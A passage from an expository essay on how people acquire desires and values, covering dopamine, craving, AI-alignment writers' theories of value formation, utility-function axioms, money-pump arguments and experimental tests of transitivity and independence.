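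Dopamine also has a lasting effect. If experimenters raise a rat's dopamine while it is eating a particular food, the rat will want that food strongly when it next encounters it, even if its dopamine has returned to normal. According to Dill and Holton, the rat has acquired a lasting desire for the food itself, rather than learned that the food is useful for getting something else. The sight of the food or something associated with it can set off this desire.

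Suppose the smoker first accepted cigarettes as a teenager because she wanted to sit with the older girls. Nicotine raises dopamine, so each cigarette strengthened her desire for more. Twenty years later, the older girls are gone, but the sight of a lighter makes her want to smoke. Smoking began as a means to friendship, and now she wants it for its own sake, without ever having had to decide that it was worth wanting.

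Dill and Holton think that ordinary pleasures create desires in the same way. As far as they know, sugar doesn't act directly on the dopamine system as drugs do, yet about 90% of rats given a choice between sugar and cocaine take the sugar. They think drugs are unusual because they can create a desire out of all proportion to the pleasure they give. Their argument about humans is less direct. They infer that humans have the same system because it would explain why cues bring on cravings, why addicts relapse long after withdrawal, and why addicts can still want a drug they know is ruining their lives.

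### Wanting, liking and reflective desire

Other desires do depend on what a person believes. Dill and Holton call these desires "cognitive" and give the example of someone who wants a new gadget, reads reviews describing it as clunky and badly made, and stops wanting it without any struggle. A cognitive desire depends on the person's reasons for it, but what the person wants need not be a means to something else. Kate's love of surgery could be a cognitive desire if she thinks surgery is worthwhile in itself and would lose interest if she stopped thinking so.

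A smoker can therefore want a cigarette in one sense and not in another. She sees a colleague's lighter and feels an urge to smoke. She thinks the cigarette isn't worth having but lights it anyway, and it tastes stale. The cue made her want it, though she neither liked it nor wanted it on reflection. On another evening, she might enjoy a cigarette that a friend hands her before she has thought of smoking.

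Habit also differs from craving. Dill and Holton point out that people can usually stop biting their nails once they start noticing that they do it. But a smoker who notices herself reaching for the packet still has to resist the craving.

These distinctions complicate the example of Hume's man, whose answers stopped at pleasure. Dill and Holton argue that past pleasure often causes a desire for chocolate without being the object of that desire, since people can crave more chocolate even when they know they won't enjoy it. If an interviewer asks such a person why she wants chocolate, "because I enjoy it" may be her best guess about what caused the desire. Her ladder would then end in pleasure, even though she isn't seeking or expecting it.

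They also show a weakness in the usual definition of a final goal. The smoker wants the cigarette, acts to get it, and doesn't want it for the sake of anything else, so by that definition smoking is one of her final goals. But few people would call it one of her values. Watson's distinction between wanting something and valuing it helps explain the difference. A chain of goals can end in something a person judges worthwhile or in something experience has trained her to pursue, and a graph of her goals would mark both with the same star.

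### Hypotheses from writers on AI

Several writers on AI alignment have proposed accounts of how humans come to have values. They offer these accounts partly as guides to what might happen in machines, but the claims about people have to fit the same evidence as any other psychological theory.

Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* begins with the observation that people handle means and ends well when they aren't thinking about them. Someone about to drive to the supermarket for chocolate hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, so he takes his car keys back out of his pocket because he no longer needs them. Yet people become confused when they discuss their goals in the abstract. "We should ban guns" and "We should save lives" feel like the same sort of belief, though the first is probably a means to the second.

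Yudkowsky's explanation is that the mind keeps track of goals in an improvised way and probably doesn't store the full history of how it came to value each thing. It is often quicker to treat something as good than to work out each time what it leads to. If he is right, a respondent in a laddering interview has to piece together her chain of reasons as she talks rather than recall it. He supports this with everyday examples but no data. The research on craving also suggests that his supermarket example is a favourable case, since the desire for a cigarette doesn't go away as easily as the desire to hold the keys.

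Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's "shard theory" gives learned rewards a larger role. They propose that when something rewarding happens, the brain strengthens the thoughts and impulses that led to it, in the circumstances where they occurred. Over a lifetime, a person builds up many influences on her decisions, or "shards", each active only in some situations. The smoker might have one that pushes her towards a cigarette on the bench outside work and another that pushes her to protect her health when she is climbing stairs. In this theory, her values are these influences, and what she does depends on which are active and how conflicts between them are resolved.

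Pope and Turner argue from general assumptions about how brains learn and from examples from ordinary life. The research on cue-driven desire fits their theory and Robinson and Berridge's narrower account equally well, but the narrower account isn't meant to explain honesty or love. Supporting the wider theory would require evidence that people acquire and lose values like these in the way reward learning predicts.

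Richard Ngo uses "value systematization" to mean coming to see one's existing values as special cases of something simpler and more general. Someone who cares about her friends, hates cruelty to dogs and gives to a food bank may decide that what she really cares about is well-being. She may then start to care about distant strangers and farmed fish, which none of her original values covered, and give up loyalties that don't fit with it.

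This reverses the order that laddering suggests. An interviewer who met her afterwards would find well-being at the top of every ladder and might suppose that her kindness to her friends had always come from a concern for well-being, when in fact she cared about her friends first. Ngo's best examples are from moral philosophy, where utilitarians have done something similar on purpose, and he compares the process to scientists finding one theory that explains many observations. Philosophers are unusually keen to unify their goals in this way, so the examples are weak evidence of how often other people do it.

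According to some writers in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways to do good, a few people go further and adopt explicit "life goals". A life goal is a final goal that someone pursues strategically in every part of her life and tries to protect from change. A nurse who works hard to save the patients on her ward but never considers other ways of saving lives has only a "life plan". A life goal can also be something other than a result to maximise, such as being a good parent.

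By this definition, anyone with a life goal also has a second-order preference, because she wants to keep wanting what she wants. The evidence for life goals is introspection and recognisable types of people, which doesn't show how common they are. It is also hard to know from someone's own account whether she has one. A woman who says she lives for her cause may be pursuing it, or she may mainly like to think of herself as pursuing it. The difference might only show when serving the cause meant doing something nobody would admire.

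## What it takes to have a utility function

A map of someone's goals can show that she wants both her health and her evenings with friends for their own sake, but not how much of one she would give up for the other. A utility function includes that information, so it requires more than goals. Mathematicians have worked out exactly which conditions her preferences must meet for her to have a utility function.

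### From a ranking to numbers

Suppose the smoker has a finite list of ways to spend an evening. A utility function fits her preferences over the list if and only if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two evenings, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she finds one evening at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, she finds the first at least as good as the third.

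Both conditions are necessary because the ordering of numbers satisfies them. They are also enough, because we can score each evening by counting the evenings on the list, including itself, that it is at least as good as. If she prefers X to Y, transitivity guarantees that X is at least as good as every evening in Y's count. X's count also includes X itself, which Y's count does not, so X scores higher. If she is indifferent between them, they score the same.

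When there are infinitely many options, even complete and transitive preferences can fail to fit a utility function. Someone might prefer any extra moment of life, however short, to any number of cigarettes, and let cigarettes decide only between lives of exactly equal length. Her preferences are complete and transitive. But a utility function would have to give each possible length of life its own stretch of numbers, running from the value of that life without cigarettes to its value with them, and the number line doesn't have room for so many separate stretches. Gérard Debreu published an example of this kind in 1954.

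Indifference can rule out a utility function even when the list of options is finite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups may be indifferent between every such pair, yet clearly prefer the first cup to the last. A utility function would have to give neighbouring cups equal numbers, which would make the first and last cups equal too, so none fits her preferences. One repair is to say that she prefers one cup to another only when its number is higher by more than some fixed amount.

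### Four axioms and a theorem

The numbers so far represent only the order of her preferences. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made them represent more than order by considering preferences over lotteries. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome is a lottery with probability 1. Their theorem is usually stated with four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, which now apply to lotteries instead of evenings. The others are:
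- **Continuity:** if she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p such that she is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
- **Independence:** she finds A at least as good as B exactly when she finds "A with probability p, otherwise C" at least as good as "B with probability p, otherwise C", for any C and any p above zero.

If her preferences satisfy all four, we can give each outcome x a utility u(x) so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a lottery that gives outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the expected utility is

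p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The axioms are necessary as well as sufficient, as Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026) put it in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*. In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) gives a computer-checkable proof of the theorem, covering both the existence and the uniqueness of the function.

For example, the smoker prefers an evening with friends to an evening alone with a cigarette, and prefers that to an evening alone without one. We can give the best evening a utility of 100 and the worst 0. To find the middle number, we offer her a choice between the evening with a cigarette for certain and a lottery: her friends come round with probability p, and otherwise she spends the evening alone with no cigarettes in the house. By continuity, some p makes her indifferent. If it is 0.4, the cigarette evening has a utility of

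0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40.

We can now predict choices that nobody has asked her about. A one-in-four chance of friends, with a cigarette evening otherwise, is worth 25 + 30 = 55 to her. An even chance of friends, with the worst evening otherwise, is worth 50, so she should prefer the first. The prediction relies on independence, which lets us replace the cigarette evening in the first lottery with the gamble she finds equally good. That lottery then amounts to a 55% chance of friends and a 45% chance of the worst evening.

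The function is unique except for its scale and zero point. If we double every number and add 7, we get 207, 87 and 7, which give the same predictions about which gambles she would accept. The cigarette evening is still 40% of the way from the worst evening to the best, just as a temperature halfway between freezing and boiling is halfway in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. The scores of 3, 2 and 1, which were good enough for her order of preference, no longer work because they put the cigarette evening halfway.

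Continuity and independence have both attracted counterexamples. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson describes someone who violates continuity: they prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any chance of death, however small, to get the second bar. People do accept a small risk of death when they cross a busy road to buy sweets, so this refusal is less sensible than it sounds.

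His example for independence is harder to dismiss. Someone prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. She also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since she risks getting nothing either way. The second pair of lotteries is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into both. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, her first preference requires

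u($1 million) > ½ u($3 million)

and her second requires

⅓ u($3 million) > ⅔ u($1 million),

which is the same as ½ u($3 million) > u($1 million). No function satisfies both.

### Numbers without calculation

The smoker never thought of the number 40. We worked it out from her preferences, and the theorem guarantees only that we can do this for consistent preferences. According to the encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory*, rational decision makers "merely act as if they maximize subjective expected utility" and need not have that concept.

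On this theory, an evening with friends has more utility because she prefers it, so the higher utility doesn't explain her preference. Her reasons might be affection, habit or boredom, and the theorem would assign the same numbers in each case.

### When any behaviour fits

So far I have taken the list of outcomes for granted. If we can describe outcomes as finely as we like, every possible sequence of choices maximises some utility function, so we learn nothing about people by saying that they have one.

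Suppose the smoker chooses gum over tea on Monday, tea over a walk on Tuesday, and a walk over gum on Wednesday. If these choices express lasting preferences, they form a cycle, and no utility function fits them. But if "gum on Monday" and "gum on Wednesday" are different outcomes, she has never faced the same option twice and can't have contradicted herself. A function that gives 1 to whatever she chose each day and 0 to whatever she turned down fits her choices. The same method can fit even self-defeating behavior, such as repeating a painful mistake every morning.

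Finer descriptions are sometimes right, though. *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses someone who prefers staying at home to going to Rome, going to Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. The cycle disappears if staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but not when it is Rome. Staying at home then covers two different outcomes, and it seems reasonable to care that one of them involves being a coward. The outcomes in Ji's model of a smoker need similar detail, because she feels guilty about a cigarette only if she could have gone without it.

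Gustafsson's rule is to treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. Under this rule, outcomes that differ in whether someone acted cowardly count as different, while those that differ only in the day of the week usually count as the same. But the rule depends on a judgement about what people may reasonably care about, which the four axioms don't supply.

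If we want to describe people rather than judge them, we can decide what counts as the same option before looking at their choices, then require one function to fit all of them. How much this rules out depends on the number of options. If someone chooses once between each pair of options, and is never indifferent, the possibilities are:

| Options | Pairs | Possible patterns of choice | Patterns that fit a ranking | Share that fit |
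|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 38% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 12% |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 720 | 2% |

If a person chose between each pair of options by tossing a coin, her choices would fit some utility function three-quarters of the time with three options, but almost never with six. If each occasion counts as a new set of options, any pattern of choices fits some utility function.

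The claim also weakens if we allow the smoker one function on Friday night and another on Monday morning. It is substantial only if the same function has to hold over time and in different settings. If no single function does, her preferences may have been inconsistent, or they may only have changed.

### The money pump

The best-known argument that people's preferences shouldn't run in a circle, even if they sometimes do, is the money pump. Frank Ramsey suggested the idea in the 1920s, and Donald Davidson and two colleagues developed it in 1955.

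*Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a newly hired academic and a corrupt dean. She can have one of three contracts:

- A: full professor, at $5,000
- B: associate professor, at $5,500
- C: assistant professor, at $6,000

She prefers A to B, and B to C, because each time she gains prestige for only slightly less money. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. She starts with A, and the dean charges $20 for every change:

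1. She pays $20 to exchange A for C.
2. She pays $20 to exchange C for B.
3. She pays $20 to exchange B for A.

She now has her original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again. According to the argument, preferences are irrational if they lead someone to pay for what she could have kept for free. This assumes she will always pay something to get a contract she prefers, however much she has already paid.

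An obvious objection is that she could foresee the later offers. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, explain how she could protect herself by reasoning backwards from the last offer. If she reached it, she would hold B and would pay to get A. So accepting the second offer means ending up with A, $60 poorer, while refusing it means keeping C, $20 poorer. She prefers C, so she would refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore means getting C for $20, which she prefers to keeping A. She makes that one trade, for something she wanted, and stops.

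Foresight defeats this pump but not every pump. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz described a persistent exploiter who defeats it by repeating any offer that she refuses. The 2020 paper gives a simpler scheme. The academic again starts with A, and knows in advance that the dean will make these offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. Exchange A for B at no charge.
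3. Exchange A for C at no charge.

At the third offer she would take C, which she prefers to A. So at the second offer she is choosing between B now and C later, and she takes B. At the first offer she is choosing between keeping A for $20 and ending up with B. If she prefers A to B by more than $20, she pays. She could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers, but she knows she wouldn't refuse them all.

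This version also answers a technical objection to backward reasoning. Someone who has already acted irrationally may have no reason to expect that she will act rationally next time, so predictions about what she would do after a mistake are unreliable. In this scheme, accepting an offer ends the process, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz need to assume only that she stays rational, and trusts herself to, as long as she hasn't yet made a mistake. If refusing the first offer were rational, she would still trust herself at the second and would take B, which she likes less than A for $20. So refusing the first offer isn't rational.

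She might instead resolve at the start to refuse every offer, and stick to that. Gustafsson replies that she will prefer C to A when the third offer comes, so keeping her resolution means acting against her preference. If the resolution changes that preference, her preferences are no longer cyclic, which is what the argument recommended. Defenders of resolute choice think that having made a good plan can itself be a reason to carry it out. I find it hard to see this as a defence of cyclic preferences, since she avoids losing money only by not acting on them.

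The argument works even if nobody ever meets such a dean. Gustafsson holds that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet. For the same reason, we can't use the argument to estimate how often real people have cyclic preferences, and need experiments for that.

### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is harder to defend. Suppose the postal worker is deciding whether to keep her round or train as a nurse, and after much thought she prefers neither. If she were indifferent, an extra $100 for staying should make her prefer to stay. If she still prefers neither, even with the $100, she has what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap.

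The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of incompleteness. Some gaps in a person's preferences can close in only one way, for instance because she has a definite preference that she would discover if she thought about it. Others could close in several ways, and others can't close at all. As an example of the last kind, the entry suggests someone might be unable to say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda.

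Gustafsson points out that completeness doesn't require a stored opinion about every pair of options. A calculator has no list of all possible sums, but it can work out any sum. On his account, a person likewise has a preference between two options if she would rank them when she compared them. This deals well with gaps that she could close by thinking, but it doesn't help the postal worker, who has made the comparison and still has no ranking.

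Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that a person may not always be able to decide which of two alternatives she prefers. They thought a theory without the completeness axiom would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but didn't develop it. Aumann developed such a theory in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He doubted that the axiom described real people, and found it hard to accept even as a standard of rationality. One of his theorems was false as stated, and in 1964 he published a correction showing which stronger assumptions would make it true.

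His approach finds a single function that agrees with every preference a person has, but where she has a gap between two options, the function still ranks one above the other or ranks them equal. *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) instead represents her preferences with a set of functions. She finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility, and she has a gap when the functions disagree about which lottery is better.

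Suppose two functions represent the postal worker. In the first, free time counts for more, and in the second, useful work does:

| Option | First function | Second function | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep her round | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Keep her round and get $100 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Train as a nurse | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |

Both functions rank the round with $100 above the round without it, so she prefers the money. They rank nursing and the round differently, with or without the $100. The average is a single function of Aumann's kind. It never contradicts a preference she has, but someone who saw only the last column would think she preferred nursing. As Dubra and colleagues note, nobody can recover her actual preferences from such a function.

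They proved that such a set exists whenever her preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and a slightly strengthened form of continuity, provided that the possible prizes form a compact space, as any finite list of prizes does. Leonetti (2025), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, answered a question they had left open by showing that a similar result for lotteries with finitely many outcomes fails if there are uncountably many prizes. *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (2019) extends the approach to preferences that also lack transitivity, as often happens when the decision-maker is a group.

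Gaps in someone's preferences can also expose them to a kind of money pump. The postal worker could exchange her round for a nursing place, since she doesn't prefer the round to nursing. She could then pay $100 to return to her old round, since she doesn't prefer nursing to the round minus $100 either. She would be back where she started with $100 less. But her preferences don't require her to make either exchange.

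Gustafsson therefore designed a scheme intended to force her. She starts with her round, and again the first offer she accepts is the last:

1. Pay $10 and keep the round.
2. Pay $20 and keep the round.
3. Exchange the round for a nursing place.
4. Exchange the round for a nursing place and pay $10.

We suppose that she has a gap between the two options at the fourth offer and might choose either. His argument adds a rule of caution that she should not go on if doing so might leave her with something worse than she can have now and can't lead to anything she prefers. At the third offer, going on might leave her with nursing minus $10, so she should take the nursing place. At the second, she might either pay $20 or wait for the nursing place, because she also has a gap between those. So under the rule she should pay $10 at the first offer, because she might otherwise pay $20 at the second.

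The weak point is the rule of caution. If the postal worker plans to refuse all four offers, she never has to turn down anything she prefers to her round. The academic with cyclic preferences couldn't do the same, because she preferred C to A when the last offer came. Gustafsson would reply that only the options still open should guide the postal worker's choice, so her earlier plan gives her no reason to refuse. But she has no reason to abandon the plan either. People who can follow a plan when they don't prefer to depart from it seem safe from this pump, so I don't think it shows that rational people must have complete preferences.

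### Three questions that come apart

Because preferences can have gaps, a person can have final goals without having a utility function. The postal worker might want both free time and useful work for their own sake. Her chains of goals would end as Hume expected, but if she can't compare the two goals where they conflict, no single function represents her preferences.

A person can also have a utility function without dividing her wants into ends and means. She might judge evenings as wholes and never want one part for the sake of another. If her preferences over lotteries of evenings satisfy the four axioms, the theorem applies to her. In Yudkowsky's example of the sick sister, recovery has a utility and penicillin is only a means, but the axioms would also allow someone to care about taking penicillin for its own sake.

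Higher-order preferences are compatible with a utility function too, because the outcomes can include what a person prefers. In one ordering that Bruckner's view allows, the smoker ranks four combinations of what she does and what she prefers. Suppose her choices between lotteries give these utilities:

| | Prefers not smoking | Prefers smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't smoke tonight | 10 | 3 |
| Smokes tonight | 0 | 4 |

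Suppose the clinic offers her a pill that might remove the craving, on condition that she doesn't smoke tonight whether or not it works. If it works with probability q, taking it has an expected utility of 10q + 3(1 − q). This is more than 4, the utility of smoking with the craving, when q is above 1/7, so she should sometimes take the pill even when it will probably fail. Her wish to lose the craving affects her decision in the same way as her preferences about any other feature of the outcomes.

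Treating the wish this way leaves out what Frankfurt and Watson were arguing about. The smoker might want to be rid of her craving because she thinks it unworthy of her, or only because she finds it unpleasant, like a cough. The table could be the same in both cases, so it can't show whether she is criticising her preference for cigarettes.

The table also represents how she ranks the four combinations now, while she has the craving. If the pill works, she might rank them differently, and perhaps stop minding whether other evenings include a cigarette. The theorem applies separately to her preferences before and after the pill, but it gives no reason to judge the pill by one set rather than the other.

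## Tests of whether people's choices fit one utility function

The smoker doesn't contradict herself if she ranks her evenings differently after taking the pill, because her preferences may have changed. To test whether people satisfy the axioms, researchers therefore prefer to compare a person's choices within an hour or over a few weeks. Many researchers use gambles for small sums, which they can describe exactly and pay out for real.

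### Tversky's five gambles

Amos Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to produce cycles in people's preferences, starting from a rule that looks sensible. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ tests are imprecise, so she hires the brighter of two applicants only if their scores differ by more than 3 points. Otherwise she hires the more experienced one. Suppose Ann scores 120 and has six years' experience, Bea scores 122 and has four, and Cath scores 124 and has two. The employer prefers Ann to Bea and Bea to Cath, because those scores are close, but she prefers Cath to Ann, because their scores differ by 4 points.

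Tversky then designed five gambles that might tempt people to use a rule like this:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the payoff as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. A difference of 1/24 is hard to see on a disc, so Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by payoff. The difference in chances between a and e is obvious, so he expected the same people to choose e over a.

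He tried the gambles on 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. The first student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time.

Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time. By that standard, six of the eight students had cyclic preferences, and Tversky judged the evidence statistically significant for five. One student explained that he went by the payoff when two gambles were similar and by the probability when they were very different. He didn't think this could make his preferences intransitive, though he wasn't sure. After Tversky explained transitivity, the students said they were almost certain their preferences satisfied it.

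Tversky tested whether he could produce reliable cycles, and he didn't claim to show how common they are. The cycles also depended on the details of the gambles. Among 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern in a short test with these gambles, but only 6 did when he made the differences in probability larger.

### Cycles or changing rankings

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, objected that someone's majority choices can run in a circle even if her ranking is transitive every time she chooses. They imagine an academic who meets a student three times a week and always picks whichever meeting place is closer to where she has just taught:

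| Day | Closest | Next | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

If the student offers her each pair of places equally often on each day, she will choose the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her preferences would count as cyclic by Tversky's standard, even though her ranking is not cyclic on any day.

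Changing rankings can't explain every pattern of choices, though. Suppose someone ranks A above B on 90% of occasions and B above C on 90%. Both must be true on at least 80% of occasions, and on all of those a transitive person also ranks A above C. In general, if P(A, B) is the probability that she chooses A over B, then

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1.

For the academic, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. If she instead chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C only 70% of the time, the left side would be 1.1, and no mixture of transitive rankings could produce those probabilities.

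Tversky's first student breaks this inequality. For gambles a, d and e, his choices give 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15. But he made only 20 choices per pair, so his percentages could differ by chance from his true probabilities. Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the inequalities together and calculated that a student whose true probabilities satisfied them could still make choices that departed from them at least this much about a third of the time. Six of the eight students broke at least one inequality, but only one student's departure was statistically significant.

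They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They converted Tversky's payoffs to 2007 dollars and added two sets of gambles, one in which every gamble had the same average winnings and one with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. One student significantly violated the inequalities in both sets of cash gambles, and nobody did in the set with non-cash prizes. They found four significant violations in 107 data sets that combined many people's choices, which is about what chance would produce.

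These results support transitivity, but they don't show that each person had one utility function, because the test allows someone to use a different ranking for every choice. A person who settled every choice by a fair coin toss would pass, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is only 0.5. Regenwetter and colleagues distinguish between wanting different things at different moments and having preferences that break an axiom, and they argue only against the claim that people do the second.

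The method also assumes that a person's ranking on one choice is independent of her ranking on the next. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011), a critical comment, contrasts this approach with another. If a student feels lucky for ten minutes and cautious for the next ten, her choices come in runs, which percentages for the whole session don't show.

According to *Risky decision making*, later attempts to repeat Tversky's study did not reproduce his pattern. Ranyard and Taylor are less sceptical in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*. They fitted a model of how people compare gambles to data from six replications, and found that many people's majority choices ran in a predictable circle, while many others' were transitive. The academic's majority choices also run in a circle, so this finding alone doesn't establish that anyone had a cyclic preference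 at any moment, but the model gives a reason to expect the circles where they appear.

The strongest recent evidence for cycles comes from lotteries that Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, based on a mathematical curiosity called the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox. Three lotteries of my own show how it works. Each pays one of three sums, with equal chances:

- A pays $2, $4 or $9
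- B pays $1, $6 or $8
- C pays $3, $5 or $7

Lotteries A, B and C all pay $5 on average. If someone plays A and B side by side, A pays more in five of the nine possible combinations. B pays more than C, and C more than A, equally often. Anyone who chooses the lottery that is more likely to pay the larger sum will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, which forms a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna report that cycles can be the most common pattern of preference over their lotteries, even after they considered explanations based on variable but transitive choice.

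Experimenters can probably produce real cycles in people's preferences by designing options that encourage people to compare them in a certain way. Cycles are much harder to find among people and gambles that nobody selected to produce them.

### The Allais choices

People can have perfectly transitive preferences and still break the axiom of independence, which von Neumann and Morgenstern needed to get from a ranking to expected utility. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the most famous example in the early 1950s. In the version that textbooks usually give in dollars, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets and first chooses between A and B, then between C and D:

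| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Option A gives $1 million for certain. Option B gives a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million, and a 1% chance of nothing. Option C gives an 11% chance of $1 million, and option D gives a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people choose A over B because they don't want to risk a certain fortune, and then choose D over C because 10% and 11% seem nearly the same and $5 million is much more than $1 million.

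No expected-utility calculation can produce both choices. If we set the utility of nothing at 0, choosing A over B requires

u($1 million) > 0.10 u($5 million) + 0.89 u($1 million),

which simplifies to 0.11 u($1 million) > 0.10 u($5 million). Choosing D over C requires

0.10 u($5 million) > 0.11 u($1 million).

The table shows why this breaks independence. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On tickets 1 to 11, A matches C and B matches D. Under independence, the tickets on which two options pay the same should not affect the choice between them, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

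Someone who makes the usual choices might rank the four options A, B, D, C. That ranking is complete and transitive, so a utility function can represent its order. But no function that values a lottery as the average of the values of its prizes can represent it. The Allais choices therefore count against using gambles to measure how much a person prefers one thing to another, the method that gave the smoker's cigarette evening a utility of 40.

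Someone who makes the usual choices can defend them by saying that getting nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than getting nothing in a gamble she would probably have lost anyway. If these are different outcomes, she hasn't broken the axiom. Distinguishing outcomes in this way also removed the cycle between staying at home, Rome and mountaineering, but people can use it to excuse any choice.

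Leonard Savage, a statistician who developed one of the standard theories of expected utility, made the usual choices at first. After setting out the tickets in a table like the one above, he changed his second choice from D to C. He wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error".

### Whether people want to obey the axioms

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people would regard their own violations of transitivity, independence and four other axioms the way Savage regarded his. They presented each axiom as a rule that could choose for the participant, using coloured circles instead of algebra. If someone accepted transitivity and chose lottery A over B and B over C, the rule would give her A instead of letting her choose between A and C. Whether she accepted the rule could affect what she was paid, so she had a reason to take the decision seriously.

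Participants accepted the axioms about 85% of the time. To check whether they would accept any rule they were shown, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as "if A is preferred to B and B to C, then C is preferred to A". Participants accepted only about 10% of these.

Participants then chose between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the axioms. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it about as often as those who had not. When a participant broke an axiom she had accepted, the researchers showed her the axiom and her choices together. She could change her choices, give up the axiom, do some of both, or leave everything as it was. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases and gave up the axiom in 13%. In just over a third of cases, they kept both the axiom and the choices that broke it.

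The laboratory experiment had 224 participants, according to Nielsen and Rehbeck's data page, and another 500 people took part in a shorter online experiment on independence. Online, people who did worse on a brief test of reflective thinking were more likely to revise their choices to satisfy independence. They could have made more careless mistakes to begin with, or they could have given in more easily to a rule shown on a screen. Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the result as only suggestive.

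Accepting an axiom resembles having a second-order preference. Someone who wants her choices to be transitive has a preference about how her preferences fit together, regardless of which lottery she likes best. Unlike the smoker, who wants to be rid of one particular preference, the participant could satisfy her rule by changing any one of three choices. She may also want to follow the rule only because she expects it to win her more money, which would make her preference instrumental.

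When participants' higher-order and first-order preferences conflicted, they changed the first-order preference more than three times as often as they gave up the higher-order one. This may be only weak support for the authority of higher-order preferences, because the first-order preferences were between lotteries with prizes of no more than $30, and people may not have felt strongly about them. Participants could also change a lottery choice with a click, which is easier than revising a craving. Those who kept both the rule and the choice that violated it were in a position more like the smoker's, though some may have been tired of the experiment.

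The experiment also makes it harder to use choices as evidence of what people want. In Caltech's *Mistakes and Rethinking Behavioral Economics*, Nielsen suggests that economists should consider the principles people like and the mistakes they make, as well as what they choose. Sprenger (2026) lists violations of axioms among the signs researchers have used to identify choices that could be improved. Treating violations this way seems fair for participants who changed their choices after seeing the conflict, but it is harder to justify for those who saw it and kept their choices.

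### Budgets and shopping baskets

Economists can also test consistency with ordinary purchases. Suppose the postal worker buys only tea and coffee, by the packet:

| | Price of tea | Price of coffee | She buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 tea, 4 coffee | $10 | $9 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 5 tea, 2 coffee | $12 | $8 |

In the first week she spent $10 on the first basket when the second would have cost $9, so she seems to prefer the first. In the second week she spent $12 on the second basket when the first would have cost $8, so she seems to prefer the second. If she would always rather have more tea or coffee than less, no utility function fits both purchases.

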